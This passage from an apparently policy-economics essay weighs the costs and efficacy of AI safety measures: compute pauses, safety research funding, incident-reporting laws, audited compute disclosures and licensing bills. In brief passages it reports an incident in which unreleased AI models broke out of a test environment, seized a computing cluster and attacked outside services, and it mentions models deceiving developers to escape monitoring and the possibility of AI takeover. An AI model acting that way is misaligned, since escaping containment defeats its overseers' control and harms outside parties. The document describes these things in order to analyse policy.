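No plan can avoid this, because the calculation already assumes that the lab does only safety research for 30 months. A real plan also has to leave some compute for building the final model. Gan shows that one such plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Under this plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Gan doesn't establish whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

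At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. The 75 percent risk at full speed assumes the fitted productivity instead, so comparing the two figures slightly understates the plan's benefit. With the fitted productivity in both cases, the plan cuts the risk from 75 to 2 percent.

Under the plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would get from the lab's AI services over five years. The loss is this small, even though customers get nothing for the first 30 months, because the services grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. Gan doesn't put a money value on either the services or the risk, so his results give the plan's efficacy but not the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it.

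A ceiling can remove much less risk if the lab meets it another way. Gan also simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and moves the freed research compute to safety work.

| Productivity, relative to fitted value | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 33 months |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 76 months |

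As research gets less productive, the baseline risk rises and the ceiling's efficacy falls from 14 percent to 6 percent and then below zero. When research is weak, the lab has to go so slowly to stay under the ceiling that a low monthly hazard, continued for years, adds up to more risk than going fast for a short time.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Waiting is better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after about nine months. Pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent left by pausing at the beginning.

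### A pause that teaches nothing

A pause can change the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. For this case Gan resets the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent.

Slowing down steadily raises the risk, because the lab takes the same steps but spends longer at every level of capability. Step hazard stays the same and state hazard grows. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches development from 18 months to 30 and raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

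An early pause lowers the risk because compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster when work resumes. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts later, the lab holds a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

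This benefit would disappear without the growth in compute. It also depends on the assumption that developing twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If it more than doubles the hazard, catching up after a pause could add risk. People who worry about a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips that allows a sudden leap when a pause ends, expect something like this.

### Judgments behind Gan's numbers

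Very few of Gan's inputs are measurements. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the rival's year of catching up are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan himself chose the equal split between state and step hazard and assumed that AI makes research ten times faster by the end of the period. His assumption that compute doubles every six months has better support, because it matches the trend in training compute since the early 2010s. The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules.

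The most important judgment is the fitted productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same fall. Because the model starts from an expert's guess about efficacy, the 8 percent risk it produces can't be independent evidence that the guess was right.

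The minimum productivity of 0.57 and the 0.69 at which Gan's plan works are the same whether the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, as long as the ceiling falls in line with the risk and a pause still cuts the hazard by the same proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the cost of the plan rises from 13 to 43 percent of five-year services. If half of the early safety knowledge is lost as models improve, the plan needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the fitted value.

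Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Better evidence on this would be valuable even if it left the estimated risk of catastrophe unchanged. A regulator who can rule out only research productivities below 0.69 has to accept the plan that gives up 13 percent of five-year services, while one who can rule out everything below the fitted value can keep both promises by giving up 4.1 percent.

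## Funding safety research

Funding safety research means giving up few benefits, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it depends mainly on its direct cost and its effectiveness. The cost is easy to find out. Nobody has measured the effectiveness, but Charles Jones's 2025 model can show how much it matters. The model covers any spending that lowers AI risk, including research.

### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

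In Jones's model, people have an income y, spend x of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest. At the end of a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The best x is the one that maximises

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

The first term is the satisfaction people get from what they consume now. The second is their chance of survival, 1 − δ(x), times the value of the rest of their lives, V, discounted by β because it comes later.

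Two numbers govern how far spending lowers the risk. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that unlimited money could remove. The second, ξ, is the fraction of this removable share that disappears if society spends an entire year's GDP. If G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, Jones's formula amounts to

remaining risk = baseline risk × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

His baseline risk is 1 percent over ten years, and he sets φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP then cuts the risk to 0.75 percent, and spending a second cuts it to 0.625 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

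Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
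| T = 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| T = 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

As spending becomes more effective, the best budget can rise and then fall. Raising ξ from 0.2 to 0.5 more than doubles the best budget because the money achieves more. Raising it again to 0.8 lowers the budget because less money is enough to remove most of the removable risk.

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random ones. He drew the baseline risk from the range 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99, with every value in each range equally likely. He also varied the value of life and the length of the period. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in 33.1 percent of runs, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and between the two in only 1.8 percent. When he let the baseline risk go as high as 10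 percent, the average budget rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8 percent.

These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending nothing is right. A government also has to pick one budget without knowing which run matches reality, and the best single budget may differ from the average of the best budgets for each run.

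### The risk at which the first dollar is worth spending

Jones derives a condition for when society should spend nothing, which is that

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Willingness to pay (WTP) is what people would give, in years of GDP, to eliminate all of the removable risk. A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, and after a little discounting those years are worth about 120 years of consumption. Baseline WTP is therefore 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so spending is worthwhile.

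Because WTP is proportional to the baseline risk, the condition converts directly into a required probability:

required probability = 1 / (ξ × T × φ × 120) = 1 / (0.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 120) = 1/300

The required probability is about 0.33 percent. Jones uses an approximation that slightly understates what the first dollars achieve, and without it the figure is 0.24 percent. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk (φ = 0.1), the required probability would be five times higher, at 1.67 percent. A fivefold cut in ξ has the same effect. These figures apply to the first dollar. Later dollars remove less risk and are harder to give up, so justifying them takes a higher probability.

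However, the 0.33 percent appears to be ten times too low. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $135,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. By Jones's calculation, even eliminating the whole 1 percent risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, which is less than the cost of the budget that comes out as optimal.

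The cause seems to be that Jones's equations count ten years of spending when they calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when they calculate the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes T from the condition, and spending is then worthwhile only if ξ × WTP is greater than 1. The required probability becomes 1 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 120), which is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. The budget of 15.8 percent of GDP is still right for people who believe the baseline risk is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Most runs of the main simulation would give a budget of zero, since Jones caps the risk at 2 percent in it.

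This change matters a lot to someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, but much less to someone who puts it at 10 or 20 percent, as many AI researchers do.

### What the money would buy

Jones has no data to support ξ. In his August 2025 slides, he describes the calculation as incomplete until someone works out how effective mitigation is, and he ends by asking which strategies are effective. His suggestions include slowing down to do safety research and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Slowing down could certainly cost several percent of GDP, but most of that would be forgone benefits, so the policy would amount to a pause with some research funding.

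Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes the same point in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He calls the paper "admirably bold" but doubts the parallel with Covid-19. The pandemic was clearly killing individual people, and the costs of responding were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what society would be investing in.

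Jones can give up the Covid parallel without losing much, because his argument rests mainly on the value of a statistical life. He told Gilson (2026) that the lesson of Covid is only that it's easy to justify large sums to prevent deaths. That's a fair reply about what people would be willing to pay, but it doesn't show that the spending would reduce the risk. Being willing to pay $100,000 for protection doesn't help if no protection is available.

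Lashkari also suggests comparing AI with climate change, whose trends are more predictable and whose disasters are more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on climate mitigation and prevention, which would be roughly $190 billion to $370 billion a year today. A rich country can therefore sustain a budget of this size against a long-term danger, although much of the climate money goes to things that engineers already know how to build.

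Lashkari also questions whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Jones assumes that development goes ahead, whereas his 2024 paper and work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Most of the safety proposals Lashkari looked at would also affect development. He puts American investment in AI at around 1 percent of GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would have been about 16 times the industry's entire investment.

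Some of Lashkari's suggestions could raise the budget. People who dislike unknown odds might plan for the worst probability they find plausible instead of the average one, and human extinction might be worse than the sum of everyone's deaths. He concludes that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. Jones handles the missing data by trying a wide range of values for ξ, which is sensible but doesn't provide evidence about which value is right.

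### Spending in 2026

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of donors, ranks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the biggest and forecasts that it will more than double its 2025 donations. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises rich donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. At that rate it would direct about $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million, some of it to other causes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

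These and the smaller funds, excluding Coefficient Giving, total about half a billion dollars for the year, though some of that is probably double counted because funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving is much bigger than Longview, so the philanthropic total is probably $1 billion or more. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has made AI resilience one of its three initial programmes. According to the bulletin, the foundation plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

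The public budgets that have been itemised are smaller. In October 2026 the British government allocated £120 million (about $160 million) to its AI Security Institute for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including a laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million of models, compute and support. American federal spending on AI is rising sharply, but *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that it remains focused on the Defense Department.

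Companies support safety research partly with compute, which is hard to add to the grants. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on pacing. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers $250 million of compute over five years, or about $50 million a year (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026).

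One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, so philanthropy supplies roughly a three-hundredth of it. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also argued that private spending is likely to be too low, because a company that slows down or pays for safety bears the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. He suggests taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research.

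### Whether researchers could use much more

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, 1 percent of GDP would pay for more than 600,000 of them. There aren't that many researchers, and training them would take years. Grantmakers are also short of staff. At this year's pace, Longview's 13 or so AI safety staff are each responsible for about $27 million. Macroscopic has about eight staff and doesn't respond to most proposals.

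Some demand for safety funding is unmet at a much smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than 100 proposals competing for one round of grants from a fund with just over $10 million in total. This suggests that the field could use more money than it now gets, though it doesn't prove that the rejected projects were good.

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers all causes, and even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be only about an eighth of 1 percent of GDP. Relying on this money would also make safety research depend on the financial success of the companies it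 is supposed to scrutinise. Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents, already has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Although researchers are in short supply, safety research can also use compute. Companies already own the chips and can reassign them much faster than universities can train researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that moves compute from its customers to safety work, mostly early on. At his baseline budget for lost customer services, the probability of catastrophe in his model falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. In both cases the total hazard falls by about half. The result assumes that extra compute reliably produces safety knowledge, and whether it does is essentially the same unknown as Jones's ξ.

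### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research makes AI more powerful as well as safer. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into successful products. If work like this makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, that cancels part of its benefit.

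The extra danger lowers efficacy. Suppose the earlier $2 billion programme, which removed 1 percent of the risk, also produces discoveries that speed up development enough to add back 0.4 percent. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the programme then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6,000, which is still very low. The programme becomes indefensible only if the added risk is as large as the risk it removes.

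Researchers disagree about whether spillovers are ever that large. Developers already put far more compute into capabilities than into safety, so without safety research they would probably make many of the same discoveries a little later. Companies will also adopt a safety technique without being forced to if it improves their product. But a single good idea can advance capabilities out of proportion to the compute spent on it, and a small speed-up could be harmful if it came just before a dangerous threshold.

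A lab has to commit compute to safety research before it knows how productive that research will be. In Gan's tests of simple rules for dividing compute, committing early has little downside unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The case for the usual advice to start funding early is therefore weaker for research with large capability spillovers.

Funders can favour projects that help safety more than capabilities. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits, and *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives cybersecurity as an example. Finding a software flaw helps whoever finds it first, but skill at detecting intrusions may help defenders more than attackers. The company wants researchers to test whether they can train models to improve mainly at defensive skills.

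The distinction would matter even more if regulators limited capability research, because companies would then gain by calling it safety research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose rules for telling the two apart. In their example, pacing cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute.

### The first billion dollars and the first trillion

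The arguments about effectiveness and absorption matter much more for a budget of several trillion dollars than for one of a few billion. The table shows the share of the baseline risk that each budget would have to remove to break even, again assuming a loss of $2,000 trillion and a constant GDP of $31 trillion a year.

| Budget | At a baseline risk of 1% | At a baseline risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
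| $1 billion | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% of GDP for ten years ($3.1 trillion) | 16% | 1.6% |
| 15.8% of GDP for ten years ($49 trillion) | 245% | 24.5% |

At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, an extra $1 billion for safety research is worth spending if it removes at least 1/20,000 of the risk. Jones's formula implies that it would remove only about 1/90,000, so the money would have to be four or five times more effective than the formula implies. That seems achievable, because funders can start with the best projects and the best people. The formula barely reflects this advantage. Jones set ξ by imagining what spending an entire year's GDP would do, and his formula makes the first billion hardly any more effective than the hundredth.

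In his slides, Jones says that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That requires a stronger assumption about what the later money achieves. Suppose the first $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk and the next $99 billion removes another 1 percent. The required probability for the full $100 billion is then 0.25 percent, so at a risk of 0.3 percent it looks better than doing nothing. But the required probability is only 0.005 percent for the first $1 billion and about 0.5 percent for the other $99 billion. Someone who believes the risk is 0.3 percent should therefore fund only the first $1 billion.

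## Reporting rules for compute and incidents

Reporting rules cost much less than even the first billion dollars of safety research, but a report lowers the risk only if someone who reads it does something they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as holding back a model or improving its safeguards. This makes the efficacy of a reporting rule harder to estimate than its cost, which is fairly easy to estimate.

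### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

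The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, as does the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

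The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes further duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The law treats more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as catastrophic, a far lower threshold than 5 billion deaths.

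New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main difference is that developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will also help pay for the state's oversight, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

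A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Serious incidents can still go unreported. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

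The laws also overlap. If California officials already know about an incident, a second report to New York will rarely add anything new. New York's law mainly provides warning 12 days earlier, which matters only if officials can use those days. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office will be able to accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. Doing so would cut some of the duplication.

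### Federal proposals

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to tell the government about large models before training them. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about 12 days. Each quarter, companies would have listed the large runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. The department would then have asked about safety tests, cybersecurity and who held each model's weights, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

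The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on two months later.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill now in Congress, would go further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

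The bill would require developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and say whether internal use of a model was involved. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations of the same kind, so its benefit depends on how much more risk it would remove than the state rules it displaced.

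### A required probability from 5,000 hours

The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected no more than 15 companies to be above the thresholds. If all 15 were, they would average about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The department didn't put a price on those hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, all 5,000 would cost $1 million a year.

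The state also has to pay people to read the reports. California's Justice Department expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Those figures don't include what developers spend. The bill's supporters told legislators that the burden on developers would be minimal compared with what they already did voluntarily.

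Adding California's $2 million to the Commerce rule's $1 million gives a rough total of $3 million a year, or $30 million over ten years. Suppose the rule would remove 0.1 percent of the risk over that period. If a catastrophe would again cost $2,000 trillion, then

required probability = $30 million / (0.1% × $2,000 trillion) = 0.0015%

The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the reporting rules is about 1 in 67,000 over the decade. If companies needed a hundred times as many hours as the department expected, it would rise to about 1 in 2,000, which is still below most published estimates of the risk. The weak point in this calculation is the 0.1 percent, which is only an assumption.

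### Whether anyone acts on a report

The efficacy of a reporting rule comes from two numbers:

efficacy = chance that the information changes an action × share of the risk removed by that change

The 0.1 percent could, for example, be a 2 percent chance that reports lead the government to demand better safeguards, multiplied by the 5 percent of the risk that those safeguards would remove. The information has to reach someone with the power to act while there is still time, and it has to change what that person does. An alarming report has no effect on a government that had already decided to act, or on one that would do nothing regardless.

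A cheap rule can therefore need a higher probability of catastrophe to justify it than an expensive one. Suppose a filing rule has companies email their reports to an office with no technical staff and no powers, while an inspection rule has experts check the reports on site and requires senior officials to respond to the findings.

| | Filing rule | Inspection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | $30 million | $3 billion |
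| Chance that reports change an action | 0.01% | 10% |
| Share of the risk removed by that change | 5% | 5% |
| Efficacy | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| Required probability | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The inspection rule costs a hundred times as much, but the probability needed to justify it is only a tenth as high.

The table leaves out the cost of false alarms. Suppose the inspection rule has a 20 percent chance of causing one over the decade, and responding to it costs $10 billion. The rule's expected cost rises by $2 billion, and its required probability rises to 0.05 percent. If officials instead respond by halting development, forgoing $1 trillion in benefits, the required probability is about 2 percent. A reporting rule with a tiny budget can therefore be expensive if it leads officials to take expensive, unnecessary action. Agreeing in advance which findings would justify which responses might reduce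 that danger.

### The Institute for Progress's five criteria

IFP suggests a way to choose policies without settling on a probability. It is concerned with AI that automates AI research, and it thinks the evidence justifies preparation but not yet a slowdown. It looks for policies that governments would be unlikely to regret even if the danger turned out to be small. They should

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
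- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

These criteria mostly limit a policy's cost and the harm it might do. None of them measures how much risk the policy would remove, so the filing rule could meet all five and still waste money.

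IFP wants companies to volunteer information about how capable their models are, how much of their research AI does, and how they divide their compute. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose safety incidents, how they manage risk, and the documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

Both recommendations would impose little burden, since neither would delay a product. Incident reports could help companies defend themselves against ordinary cyberattacks even if no catastrophe was ever likely. They are also well targeted, whereas information about staffing and compute would cover a lot of harmless research.

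The greatest weakness of voluntary disclosure is that it is unfair to cautious companies. A company that publishes its failures may get bad press and give its rivals useful information, while those rivals stay silent. A legal duty to disclose solves this problem among American companies but does little about foreign ones.

The risk of misuse depends on the powers the bill grants. An office that only collects reports can't easily favour one company by blocking another. But the FRONTIER Act, which IFP cites as an example of good incident reporting, would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency. IFP's assessment doesn't cover such provisions.

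### Verified disclosure of compute

Figures on how a company uses its compute could give earlier warning than incident reports, which arrive after something has gone wrong. For instance, they could show that the company is moving chips from serving customers to building more capable models. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish such figures and let auditors check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips would need these audited disclosures. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out how the disclosures could work.

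1. The company logs every computing job, including how many chip-hours it took and who ran it.
2. Staff and AI classifiers separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Work that advances both capabilities and safety counts as capability work.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen research projects that it says don't advance capabilities.
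4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The auditor has to establish that the logged jobs are what the company says they are and that the company has no hidden chips. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even during a slowdown. They suggest that companies start by including the figures in the frameworks they publish under SB 53, so that misreporting carries a penalty.

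Anthropic already publishes some figures voluntarily. According to EconoTimes, it estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July. It plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

Disclosure alone wouldn't slow anyone down. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think the extra year probably wouldn't prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on a more lasting measure. If disclosure made such a cap 5 percentage points more likely, and the cap removed 10 percent of the risk, disclosure would have an efficacy of 0.5 percent, and 5 percent of the cap's cost would count as a cost of disclosure.

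### Leaks and box-ticking

Companies worry that detailed reports would help their competitors. When the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

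Governments can protect secrets in a similar way. The Commerce Department would have kept companies' answers confidential. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, California's annual incident report will be anonymized, and state officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security before passing on an individual report. IFP argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry-wide technical trends already, though it accepts that some breakthroughs should stay private. But fewer people can act on a confidential report, so protecting secrets may lower the rule's efficacy.

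Box-ticking is a more serious problem for the California law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. An analysis for the California Assembly acknowledges that the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

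Even a weak plan is public, so outsiders can criticise it, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own promises if someone finds out. The audits in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would make broken promises easier to detect, and are probably much more useful than another set of forms.

### Compute as a measure of danger

The 10²⁶ threshold is also a crude guide to which models are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates. Extra compute probably improves ability more in reasoning training, which comes after the main training run, so a model can improve a lot with little more compute. A rule about single large runs also misses most research. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took about 10 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent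 on research compute in 2024.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter for choosing which models get closer scrutiny. Regulators would then use tests and risk assessments to decide what to do about those models. They would also update the threshold and combine it with other measures. This defence works well for reporting rules, because reporting a harmless model takes a company a few hundred hours, whereas banning one could cost billions of dollars.

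It does less to address the opposite worry, that a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and its developer would never have to report anything. The FRONTIER Act may make this worse. Its sponsors' summary mentions a power to raise the compute threshold but not one to lower it, which officials would need if dangerous models came to need less compute to train.

### A first step to heavier rules

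Opponents also fear that reporting will lead to much stricter regulation. They have some reason to, since Lifland presents verified disclosure as a first step toward pacing and wants pacing to begin as soon as possible.

A reporting rule can make later rules more likely, and to someone who opposes those rules, this can matter far more than the paperwork. If she thinks a ban would do $20 trillion more harm than good, and that a reporting rule makes a ban 1 percentage point more likely, she should add $200 billion to the rule's expected cost. At a baseline catastrophe risk of 1 percent, removing 0.1 percent of that risk is worth only $20 billion, so she should oppose the rule even if filing the reports is free.

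But she may be wrong that the reports would make a ban more likely. Good information could show that a ban was unnecessary, and the government might impose one even without the reports. IFP expects that if serious risks appear when nobody has prepared for them, public pressure could produce crude measures, and it cites a recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. If reporting made a ban 1 percentage point less likely, the same $200 billion would count as a benefit of the rule.

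## Licensing frontier models

Unlike a reporting rule, a licensing rule stops a developer from training or releasing a frontier model until an official approves it. A mandatory test is weaker, since the developer has to take it but doesn't have to pass. Under a veto, the developer can go ahead unless the government intervenes. The difference between licensing and a veto matters most when the agency is understaffed, because licensing then holds back safe models while a veto lets dangerous ones through.

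### What the proposals require

Few American proposals described as licensing or approval would require a developer to ask for permission. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the most restrictive state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a Department of Energy testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not release such a system without taking part and giving the department whatever it asked for, which could include the code, training data and model weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval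 framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as having them. The department would report on each model's risks, but a developer could release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill would therefore require testing but not approval, though it also tells the department to recommend licensing requirements to Congress within 360 days.

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have let the government stop a release. Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues. Developers would have evaluated their own models and notified a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited a model if the developer had not sufficiently mitigated its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released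 a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. Because the bill banned a release only if the office had already prohibited the model, it gave the office a veto. The bill did not cover loss of control, and would have done little about the risk of an AI takeover.

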